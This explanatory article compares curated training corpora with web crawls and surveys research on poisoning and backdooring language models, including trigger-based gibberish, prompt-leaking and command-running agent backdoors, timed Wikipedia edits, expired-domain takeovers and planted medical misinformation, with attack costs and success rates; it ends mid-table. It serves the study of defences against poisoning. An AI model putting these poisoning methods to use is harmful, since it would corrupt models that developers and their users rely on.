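# What is lost and gained when language models are trained on curated, trusted sources

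## What does it mean to train a model on trusted sources?

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, called its corpus. The first and largest stage of this training is called pretraining. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the units of text a model reads, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. The corpora for the large models of 2026 contain tens of trillions of tokens, and much of the text comes from the open web, where anyone can publish.

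Anyone who can publish text can try to influence the models that later train on it. Poisoning means placing text in a corpus to change what the trained model does. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue, called the trigger, such as an odd phrase that ordinary users would never type.

One proposed defence is to train on sources that someone has vetted. Developers choose text in several ways, and people who call a source "trusted" may have quite different qualities in mind.

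### From crawl to corpus

A corpus usually starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Few developers have to do all of this themselves, because they can use Common Crawl, a free, regularly updated copy of much of the public web. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, report that it held around 250 billion pages in late 2023 and grew by three to five billion every month. Common Crawl is not a random sample of the web, because it grew from a list of starting addresses that contributors compiled in 2008, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. They add that large crawls of this kind lean towards English and towards wikis, news sites and blogs.

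The later steps are easiest to follow in a single model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives figures for almost every stage. Reflection began with 245 billion raw pages, some from Common Crawl and some from other suppliers.

1. Text extraction. Software strips away menus and page code and keeps the words. Reflection wrote its own extractor because the free ones often damage equations and program code.
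2. Removal of duplicates. Dropping exact copies left 97 billion documents. Dropping near-copies then cut the English and technical text from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion. (Other languages went through a separate process.)
3. Filtering. Simple rules, about document length for example, brought the 53 trillion down to 19.5 trillion. Classifiers, which are small models that grade text, halved that to 9.7 trillion.
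4. Mixing. The engineers combined the surviving web text with program code and scientific documents and decided how often to repeat each kind. They had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens and stretched them to 23.8 trillion.
5. Training. The model worked through the mixture in just under four weeks.

General English web text shrank the most, from 101 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion, about a fifteenth of its original size. Duplicates made up more than half of that loss. Even so, developers who train on "the web" have already rejected most of it, and the argument for trusted sources is about how they should decide what to reject.

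### Judging the text, judging its origin, adjusting the dose

Albalak and colleagues break every selection method into two parts. A utility function *v* gives each document *x* a number, *v*(*x*), and a selection mechanism uses that number to set how many copies of *x* enter the corpus. The method is a filter if the number of copies can only be 0 or 1, and mixing if it can be any whole number. The scheme allows *v* to depend on the words of the document or on where the document came from.

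A content filter selects pages by their text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) trained a small open model on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. For one of the main web sources, it kept only the pages that a classifier had given an educational score of 3 or more, about a quarter of the total. A filter like this can grade billions of pages with little compute, and it needs no information about who wrote them.

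That last property is also its weakness. Some site owners run a tool named Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched for this nonsense in FineWeb, a filtered public version of Common Crawl, and found one maze page among more than 443 million documents. The page's text wandered from "the Red Sox against the Dutch" to the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter had rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. One page is very little, and the paper's reconstruction of the filtering process stopped 97% of the maze pages. But the maze's text is crude and isn't designed to get past a classifier. Clean, plausible prose written by an attacker is much harder for a content filter to detect.

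Classifiers also differ in what they rate as good text. Reflection's engineers tested two popular public classifiers on a small set of clearly good and clearly bad pages. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52. The engineers had chosen those pages to expose weak spots, but the scores were also low on a sample of ordinary web pages, at 0.60 and 0.66. The second test measured agreement with a language model that Reflection had instructed to apply its own standard of quality, so a low score there shows a difference in standards as much as a mistake. OPEN-1B's web text came from datasets filtered with these two classifiers.

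A curated corpus is assembled from a chosen list of sources instead of from a general crawl. Source vetting selects text by its origin, so a page from outside the list is excluded even if it is well written. *The German Commons* (2025), for example, collects 154 billion tokens of legal, scientific, cultural, political, news, economic and web text from established providers with verifiable licences.

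Vetting requires provenance, the record of where a text came from, who made it and how it reached the corpus. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, observe that most pretraining datasets include little or no provenance information. Vetting also leaves less text to train on. The German Commons, the largest collection of openly licensed German text, holds about one token for every 150 that Beam trained on.

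Many developers already vet sources in a weak way, with blocklists. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) blocks web domains known to be malicious, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes using a US government list of piracy markets to help decide which sites to leave out. Unlike a curated corpus, which includes only approved sources, a blocklist lets in every source that nobody has complained about, so an attacker can get around it by registering a new domain in a few minutes.

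Weighting keeps most of the text but changes how often each part is used in training. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip maker NVIDIA describes giving datasets of higher estimated quality a larger share of the training mix, and switching to mainly high-quality text, such as Wikipedia, in the second phase of pretraining. Beam trained on its program code 2.3 times on average and on its general English web text 1.5 times. Reflection's engineers sorted the English web pages into twenty quality grades, kept the top nine, and repeated the best pages about twice. They had first tried narrower selections on small test models. The smallest test model did best on the top three grades and the largest on the top six, so the engineers used a wider selection for the full model.

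Weighting is the weakest defence among these methods because it makes a planted page a smaller share of the training data but doesn't remove it.

### Four earlier corpora

Few corpora rely on one method alone. Desai and colleagues compare four that much later work built on.

| Corpus | Makers | Size | How text got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | Researchers at OpenAI | 0.04 terabytes, English | Web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 "karma", the site's measure of users' votes |
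| The Pile | A volunteer group, later the non-profit EleutherAI | 0.8 terabytes, English | Chosen collections of books, academic papers, code and other text, mostly unfiltered, plus a filtered part of Common Crawl |
| ROOTS | BigScience, a workshop of over 1,000 researchers from 60 countries | 1.6 terabytes, 59 languages | A joint effort guided by stated values, with rules to remove repetitive text, search-engine bait and page code |
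| Dolma | The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | 5.4 terabytes, English | Several kinds of source, with rule-based quality filters and toxicity filters fitted to each |

The Pile is closest to source vetting, because its developers chose named collections and included most of them whole. Dolma is closest to content filtering, and ROOTS falls somewhere between. WebText, which OpenAI used to train GPT-2, is harder to place because OpenAI selected pages using Reddit users' votes instead of judging the prose or the publisher. A page needed only a few votes to be included. OpenAI also removed Wikipedia, the source later developers favoured most, because the tests it planned to run on the model contained Wikipedia text.

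Dolma is 135 times the size of WebText. At that scale, people can read only a tiny fraction of the text, which largely explains why developers came to rely on automatic filters.

### What "trusted" runs together

People who call a source trusted may mean that its text is accurate, well written, lawful to use, or authentic, meaning that it comes from the person or organization it names. In discussions of data poisoning, they often mean that outsiders cannot alter the text. A source can have some of these qualities without the others.

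A developer who vets sources by asking whether the institution is respectable and the documents are authentic can still let in false text. For example, a national archive might hold the daily bulletins of a wartime propaganda ministry. The bulletins are genuine, and the archivists know who issued each one and when. They are also out of copyright, cleanly written, and protected from changes by outsiders. All of them would pass the developer's check, although many are false.

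Developers routinely treat Wikipedia as a standard for good text. Desai and colleagues note that similarity to Wikipedia is a popular proxy for quality, and *GLM-5* (2026) describes using its entries to tune a classifier that picks out pages rich in knowledge. Yet strangers can edit most Wikipedia articles. Another editor may remove a false sentence after noticing it, but a crawler can copy the page before then.

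The Pile, which included a collection of books called Books3, disappeared from its official website after a takedown notice under US copyright law. The notice did not concern whether the books were accurate or well written. Developers have continued to use The Pile.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a corpus whose sources were screened for permission. For its model Apertus 1.5, the institute removed datasets with restrictive licences and websites that had opted out of AI crawling. The remaining 17 trillion tokens are still mainly web text, in more than 1,000 languages. The institute also filters for quality and toxicity, but it screens origin only for permission, and an attacker can easily put an open licence on a poisoned page. When a licensed corpus does resist poisoning, it is mainly because only a short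 list of institutions supplies it, and the licences add very little.

### How far developers have moved by late 2026

Several pressures push developers towards choosing their sources.

- Planted text gets past filters that judge only the surface, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* draws the conclusion that developers need to check either the correctness of the content or its provenance.
- Machine-written text is filling the web, and in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) the Chinese company DeepSeek describes removing mass-generated pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, a decline in models that learn from other models' output.
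- Copyright claims, such as the one against The Pile, turn text without a clear licence into a legal risk.
- Publishers increasingly tell AI crawlers to stay away, and the Swiss institute honours such refusals even in copies of their pages that date back to 2013.

Developers often object to machine-written text only when they don't know how it was made, as with a page from an unknown site. OpenAI lists text from its own earlier models among the training material for GPT-6 Astra, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that NVIDIA had Alibaba's Qwen models write quiz questions and summaries of court cases to train its model. In both cases, the developer knows how the text was made. *GLM-5* describes a stricter approach, with filters meant to keep all AI-generated text out of its mathematics and science data.

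So far these pressures have changed the proportions of training sources more than the sources themselves. Ziems and colleagues found that most developers still include an open web crawl that overlaps at least partly with Common Crawl, and technical reports from 2026 show the same pattern. General web text makes up 40% of Beam's training tokens, and Reflection's code category contains further web pages about programming. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, filtered and synthetic web-crawl text makes up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and about 38% of the last 5 trillion, where the emphasis shifts from variety to quality. The data pool for *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a family of models small enough to run on a phone, includes filtered Common Crawl among its 194 sources. DeepSeek prioritizes scientific papers and technical reports in its collection of long documents, but keeps web pages too.

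Some models are trained only on curated corpora, but they are small. According to GENCI, the French agency that provides supercomputers for research, the Pleias 1.0 models have between 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Beam has 501 billion. The Pleias models were trained on Common Corpus, a public collection of about 2 trillion tokens with reuse information for each document. The Common Pile, an English counterpart, contains 8 terabytes of text from openly licensed sources, according to The Decoder.

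Much less is known about the training data of the leading commercial models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, licensed data and text from physical documents, but gives no proportions. European Union law requires such a summary from every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must list the top 10% of the web domains that the provider scraped, though the requirement is lower for small firms. In that field, OpenAI and Anthropic both described kinds of site, such as technical documentation or research repositories, but named no sites. An outsider cannot work out from either company's summary how much of the corpus came from vetted sources. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker, counts 80 published summaries and 46 models for which its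 researchers could find none. The researchers gave Pleias 1.0 an A for transparency, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and Claude Opus 5 a C.

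## How few planted documents does it take to change a model?

Vetting shuts out much harmless text, so its value depends partly on how little planted text can do damage. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the corpus. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker would have to plant more of it, which made these models look safer than small ones. For Beam, a share of 0.1% would be almost 24 billion tokens. Few attackers could publish that much, let alone unnoticed.

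### Poison as a share of the corpus

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) worked on this assumption in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. They then trained the models to act as chatbots, using example conversations and judgements about which of two answers is better. All of this later data was clean.

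The team planted four behaviours, each in its own set of models:

- Gibberish. After the trigger, poisoned models produced nonsense for up to 100% of prompts. Without the trigger, their answers were as fluent as those of clean models.
- Leaking. After the trigger, the models repeated the instructions in front of them, which may be private. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger extracted more text than a hand-crafted request extracted from clean models.
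- Harmful compliance. The aim was to make models answer dangerous requests after the trigger. Later training overwrote this backdoor, and the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, though the trigger often made their answers incoherent.
- Slanted beliefs. With no trigger at all, the models leaned towards a chosen product or a false fact, such as California being larger than Texas.

Three of the four behaviours therefore persisted through later training. The team then reduced the share of poisoned data for the gibberish attack, the strongest of the four, and found that it still worked at 0.001% of the corpus.

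Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of a model's training data. By an earlier estimate, outsiders could alter at least 6.5% of the text in the copies of Wikipedia that developers download. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the tokens in the dataset Zhang's team used, so an attacker could poison a little under 0.3% of that dataset by tampering with Wikipedia alone.

Every model in the experiment trained on 100 billion tokens, so a given share of planted text always meant the same amount. The results therefore could not show whether the effect depended on the share or the amount.

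### Poison as a number of documents

A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size had versions trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also had versions trained on half and double that amount. The corpora ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus at random positions and trained every combination three times.

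The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. The team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 already means visibly damaged writing. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

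The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the following shares:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 planted tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the corpus for the 13-billion-parameter model
- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the 600-million-parameter model

Planted documents made up about a twentieth as much of the largest model's training data as of the smallest's, yet the attack worked on both. Souly and colleagues suggest that more clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models make up for this because they need fewer examples to learn something.

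The effect was similar across model sizes but not identical. In the charts Anthropic published with the study, 250 planted documents ended up raising perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes. For the smallest model, 250 documents may be near the minimum needed to change its behavior.

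Zhang and colleagues' earlier results also fit the idea that an attack needs a fixed amount of planted text. Their gibberish attack worked clearly with a million tokens (0.001% of 100 billion) but not with 100,000 (0.0001%). Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, and worked with 420,000 tokens. The agreement is only rough because the two teams used different documents and tested at different stages, but both thresholds fall somewhere in the hundreds of thousands of tokens.

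A model might learn to produce gibberish unusually easily because the behaviour is so crude. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. To save computing power, they took a half-trained public model and continued its training with poisoned examples at rates from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever the rate. The result was similar in fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed.

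### What survives later training

A backdoor matters to users only if it is still there when the developer releases the model. When Souly and colleagues kept training the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly. The pace depended on how the poisoned documents had been spread through the earlier training. In one test, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each further drop of the same size took much more clean text than the last.

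Training aimed at the behaviour worked faster. When the team fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This case favoured the defender, because the corrective examples targeted the behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does has to hope that general safety training covers it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their main backdoor, which produces gibberish, survives later training. The evidence that it can comes from Zhang and colleagues' models.

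In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive a full course of later training. They built command-line agents, models that carry out requests by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from an attacker's server. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% was poison. The models then went through three stages of clean training, on example conversations, preference judgements, and command-line tasks with automatic scoring.

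The results depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a kind of ordinary file path that could turn up in a user's own request, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. On a single try, the rate was 50.9%. The test paths did not appear in the planted documents, so the model had learned the general pattern. Hu and colleagues used the 32-try measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

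With the other trigger, a rare string of symbols, the 32-try rate was only 10.5% and the single-try rate was 1.8%. The design of the planted documents also mattered. Hu and colleagues compared two designs, and the figures above all come from the stronger one. With the weaker design, the largest agent's 32-try rate was 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the fully trained agents never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of samples on the team's own test prompts. They also did about as well as clean models on general benchmarks.

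A 0.1% share of this corpus is about 100 million tokens, far more than Souly and colleagues planted. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses, using the rare trigger and the 4-billion-parameter model. When they planted 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as many planted documents gave only 0.8%, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. But the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect was probably real, though tiny.

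With 250 documents, the rate was 0.0% in all five runs that Hu and colleagues tried, which covered three model sizes and both triggers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues, because the documents were much shorter. At the rates Hu and colleagues give, each held about 200 tokens, so 250 held about 50,000, roughly an eighth of the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the gibberish required, but the effect was barely measurable. Making an agent run a harmful command after three stages of clean training seems to take far more planted text than making a model produce gibberish straight after pretraining, so 250 documents is not a general threshold for poisoning.

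### How often planted text reaches a corpus

In these experiments, researchers added the poisoned documents directly to the training corpus. A real attacker has to publish them and hope that a crawler copies them and the filters let them through. Anthropic regards getting documents into the corpus as the attacker's main difficulty, ahead of the number of documents needed.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of poisoning pretraining data through one route, the comments people leave on web pages they don't own. They broke that chance into three parts.

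1. The page has to take comments. The team scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.
2. The comment has to survive text extraction. The team put planted text in place of real comments in stored copies of pages, so nothing went onto a live site, and 71.9% of the planted comments came through.
3. The page has to pass the filters. The team used the filters behind Dolma 3, a successor to the Dolma corpus. Simple rules kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, which leaves about 5.5%.

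Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

An attacker would therefore need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 planted pages into the corpus. Most would fail immediately because the page has no comments, and only about 6,300 would put any text on a page. Graf and colleagues judge that automated posting could reach this volume.

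The filters did little to single out the planted text. They passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters grade whole documents, so a short comment under a respectable article mostly passes or fails with the article.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Many sites have moderators or spam protection that doesn't show in a stored copy of the page, so the true odds may be lower. But an attacker who studied a particular developer's filters might do better than random. The estimate also covers only one set of filters, and large AI companies use their own crawlers as well as Common Crawl.

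Graf and colleagues also take a risk in combining the 190,000 attempts with Souly and colleagues' threshold. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them hold fewer than 10,000 words, a small fraction of the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' documents. An attacker using comments this short would probably need many more of them to plant the same backdoor. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed the gibberish attack but left about two-thirds of the planted claims about products. Their estimate is therefore a better guide to the spread of slanted opinions than of backdoors.

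Some people are already trying to get bad text into training data. In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began urging website owners to feed AI crawlers code with deliberate errors. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's wish "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. When Landymore wrote, nobody knew how many sites would take part or whether developers would filter the code out. The project aims to make models worse in general rather than to plant a backdoor, and none of these experiments measured how much bad code that would take.

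### Does size protect a model?

Graf and colleagues also trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on planted text to see whether it would change the models' preferences. The text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and contained no trigger. The team then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

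With poison at 0.1% of tokens, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points in the smallest model and 19.0 in the largest. After further training on clean example conversations, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the rise and the largest only 2.6. This evidence suggests that later training removes planted opinions more completely from larger models. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, however, larger agents were more likely to keep the backdoor. With the ordinary file path as the trigger, the 32-try rate after all later training was 13.1% for the smallest agent, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest.

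| Study | Parameters | Planted text as models grow | Planted behaviour | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | Same amount, smaller share | Gibberish after a trigger | About the same at every size, before later training |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Same amount, same share | Harmful command after a trigger | Stronger in larger models, after later training |
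| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Larger amount, same share | Preference for a company, no trigger | About the same before later training at the highest dose; weaker in larger models after it |

Some of the disagreement comes from the stage at which each team tested its models. Straight after pretraining, Souly and colleagues found little difference between model sizes, and so did Graf and colleagues at their highest dose. At Graf and colleagues' lowest dose, 0.001%, the effect grew with model size, from 3.0 points to 11.2. But their larger models trained on more text, so the same share meant about 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. One would expect the effect to grow this way if the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training text.

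The studies do conflict on what later training does. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association while they learn other things. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite, possibly because they studied a general preference with no trigger. Clean conversations almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the response to it, whereas any conversation can change a general preference. This can't be the whole explanation, because the slanted beliefs that Zhang and colleagues planted also had no trigger, yet they lasted through later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear link to size.

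Hu and colleagues' trend is also less certain than the headline figures suggest. Even at the 0.1% dose, the three runs of the middle-sized agent ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. In a test with a smaller dose, they planted 50,000 documents with the rare trigger in one run at each model size, scaling the corpus to the model. The 32-try rates from the smallest model to the largest were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. These rates show no trend, but single runs vary too much to settle whether one exists.

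Studies of fine-tuning provide some further evidence, though the attacker needs access to a later and usually better guarded stage. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, report that poisoning had a stronger effect on a model with 3 billion parameters than on one with 1 billion. They also cite earlier work in which a 72-billion-parameter model picked up backdoors much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

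All four pretraining experiments were much smaller than the training of a leading model. Beam has almost 40 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, and its training run was about 90 times as long. If 420,000 planted tokens were enough to change a model like Beam, they would make up about one token in 57 million. The flat trend from 600 million to 13 billion parameters makes that plausible, but none of the experiments tested it at close to Beam's size.

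Many large developers also train differently, switching to higher-quality text late in pretraining, as NVIDIA does. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well the effects of poisoning last through that phase. The backdoors in these studies were also all simple: a burst of nonsense, a change of language, or one fixed command. It is still unknown whether planted text could teach a coding agent to put a different, well-hidden flaw in each program it writes, or how many documents that would take.

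## How much protection does choosing sources give?

The case for vetting sources rests on three claims:

1. Strangers can write on the open web, and some of what they write ends up in training corpora.
2. A small amount of planted text can change a model, so a content filter would have to catch nearly all of it.
3. If developers take text only from places where strangers can't write, attackers have no way in.

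There is good evidence that strangers can get their text into a training corpus. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, about one attempt in 770 put a planted comment into the training data. The simulation used the filters of Dolma 3, a corpus that draws 97% of its documents from Common Crawl and only 0.067% from Wikipedia. An attacker who tried every Common Crawl page could therefore affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes.

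If a filter catches a share *c* of planted documents, an attacker who wants *n* of them in the corpus has to get *n* ÷ (1 − *c*) to the filter. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to make models produce gibberish. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would need 2,500 to reach a filter that catches 90%, 25,000 if it catches 99%, and 250,000 if it catches 99.9%. An attacker with automated tools could plausibly manage 2,500 or 25,000.

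Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would have to catch almost every planted document. They also doubt that filters would have many clues for spotting them, because the more effective ones in their study state the planted rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair.

Filters protect better against elaborate attacks, because those attacks need more text. The strongest backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments took about 500,000 documents. To get that many past a filter that caught 99% of them, an attacker would have to produce 50 million.

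The claim that vetting sources keeps all attackers out is the weakest of the three, because some of the sources developers trust most accept text from strangers, and a trusted web address can change owners.

### Counting exposures

A simple model helps to compare the routes into a corpus. Call each occasion on which a model trains on a planted document an exposure. Then:

exposures = sum over all sources of (attempts × chance of survival × times the source is repeated in training)

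Vetting removes most sources from the sum. It also tends to lower the first two terms for the sources that remain, since few attackers can get an article into a scientific journal and editors reject some of those who try. But developers often train on their most trusted text several times, which raises the third term.

Suppose an attacker makes 920 edits to an online encyclopedia, 60 of them survive, and the developer trains a model on the encyclopedia four times. The model then gets 240 exposures to the attacker's edits.

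| Route | Attempts | Chance of survival | Times repeated | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the open web | 185,000 | 0.13% | 1 | about 240 |
| Encyclopedia edits, no repeats | 920 | 6.5% | 1 | about 60 |
| Encyclopedia edits, four repeats | 920 | 6.5% | 4 | about 240 |

The numbers of attempts and repeats are invented for the example. Graf and colleagues estimated the survival rate for comments. The rate for the encyclopedia is an estimate for English Wikipedia from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023).

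The table exaggerates how much easier the encyclopedia is to attack. Most of the 185,000 attempts on the web fail before the attacker posts anything, whereas an encyclopedia's moderators would notice hundreds of bad edits. Still, a developer who keeps one editable source and repeats it may give up much of the protection gained by dropping the web. A developer who uses both sources faces both risks, or about 480 exposures in this example.

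The figure of 240 is based on the assumption that four readings of one document count as much as four separate documents. If each repeat counts for a fraction *w* of a new document, the 60 edits count as 60 × (1 + 3*w*) documents. That gives 60 if repeats add nothing, 150 if they count for half, and 240 if they count in full.

No experiment in this literature measures *w* directly, but there are some hints. Models learn from documents in batches, adjusting their parameters after each batch. When Souly and colleagues put more planted documents in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that for an attack to work, the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments in response to poison. If so, a repeat of a planted document should count, because it comes in a later batch and causes another adjustment.

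Graf and colleagues' attacks also relied on repetition, with only 40 short texts making up all the poisoned data in each. If the texts were about as long as the team's planted comments, the largest model was trained on each one roughly 260 times at the lowest dose. Its preference for the chosen company rose by 11.2 points on statements that were not among the 40. Repeating a few texts can therefore shift a model's preferences beyond those texts, but the team did not train a comparison model on the same amount of varied text.

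Variety may matter too. Hu and colleagues spread their planted documents over 10,000 topics and up to 50 styles because they wanted the backdoor to carry over to new situations. They trained on the corpus only once, so their results provide no evidence about repeats. A repeated document may be nearly as effective as a new one for planting a crude behaviour, but less effective for planting one that has to work in many settings. In that case, 240 is at the high end.

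### Attacks on trusted sources

Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes. But developers usually download Wikipedia as a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopedia that its operator, Wikimedia, releases regularly. A snapshot keeps any false sentence that was live when the copy was made.

Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles are copied into snapshots on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it is copied. They made no edits themselves, but compared the schedule with 18 months of editing history and estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits to English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. The estimate leaves out bans and limits on rapid editing, which would lower the rate. It also allows only one attempt per article, although an attacker could try again.

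Many smaller Wikipedias are easier targets. Of the 35 other languages that Carlini and colleagues analysed, 22 had higher rates than English. The median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. At the highest rate, the 920 edits in the example would produce about 930 exposures instead of 240. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

Carlini and colleagues found a different weakness in large image datasets, whose publishers often release only a list of web addresses and captions. Each user then downloads the images from the original sites. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy it and put up different images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied. One dataset was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting the images had taken nearly a year and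 some of the domain names had already expired.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the team bought a few lapsed addresses from each and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures in a collection of about 400 million. A model trained on the altered collection misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also searched two of the collections for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

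These experiments used pictures, but a developer who approves a list of websites for a text corpus runs the same risk. The developer judged the organization that owned each address at the time, but a later crawl may collect text from a new owner.

### Planted medical misinformation

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues at New York University tested the effect of planted medical falsehoods by adding false articles to copies of The Pile. According to TechSpot, the 60 topics they chose, from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, appeared in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write convincing misinformation, and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered data gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

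The team then tried smaller amounts of misinformation. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical tests, and that later training on example instructions did not repair them.

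Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the attacker must poison a fixed share of the corpus. If the number of documents matters instead, as it did for Souly and colleagues' backdoors, 2,000 might be enough. The two cases may differ, though, because a backdoor's trigger appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, whereas a false claim about vaccines is contradicted by many true ones, and by more of them in a larger corpus.

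The Pile includes both vetted and open sources of medical text. Most papers in PubMed, a US government database of biomedical research, have gone through a journal's editors, but The Pile's web collections include the kind of page anyone can publish. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works, describes how an attacker could hide an article in a web page's code, where visitors would not see it but a crawler might collect it. The team's example was a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

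A developer who took medical text only from PubMed would close off that route. The study does not show how many attacks this would prevent, because the team put its misinformation articles straight into the corpus and measured the damage they did.

### What provenance checks add

The text a developer downloads from a chosen source may differ from the text that someone vetted. Provenance checks help detect such differences. The most common is a checksum, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing the file changes the code, so a developer who has the publisher's checksum can tell whether a download matches the original.

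| Check | What it prevents or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
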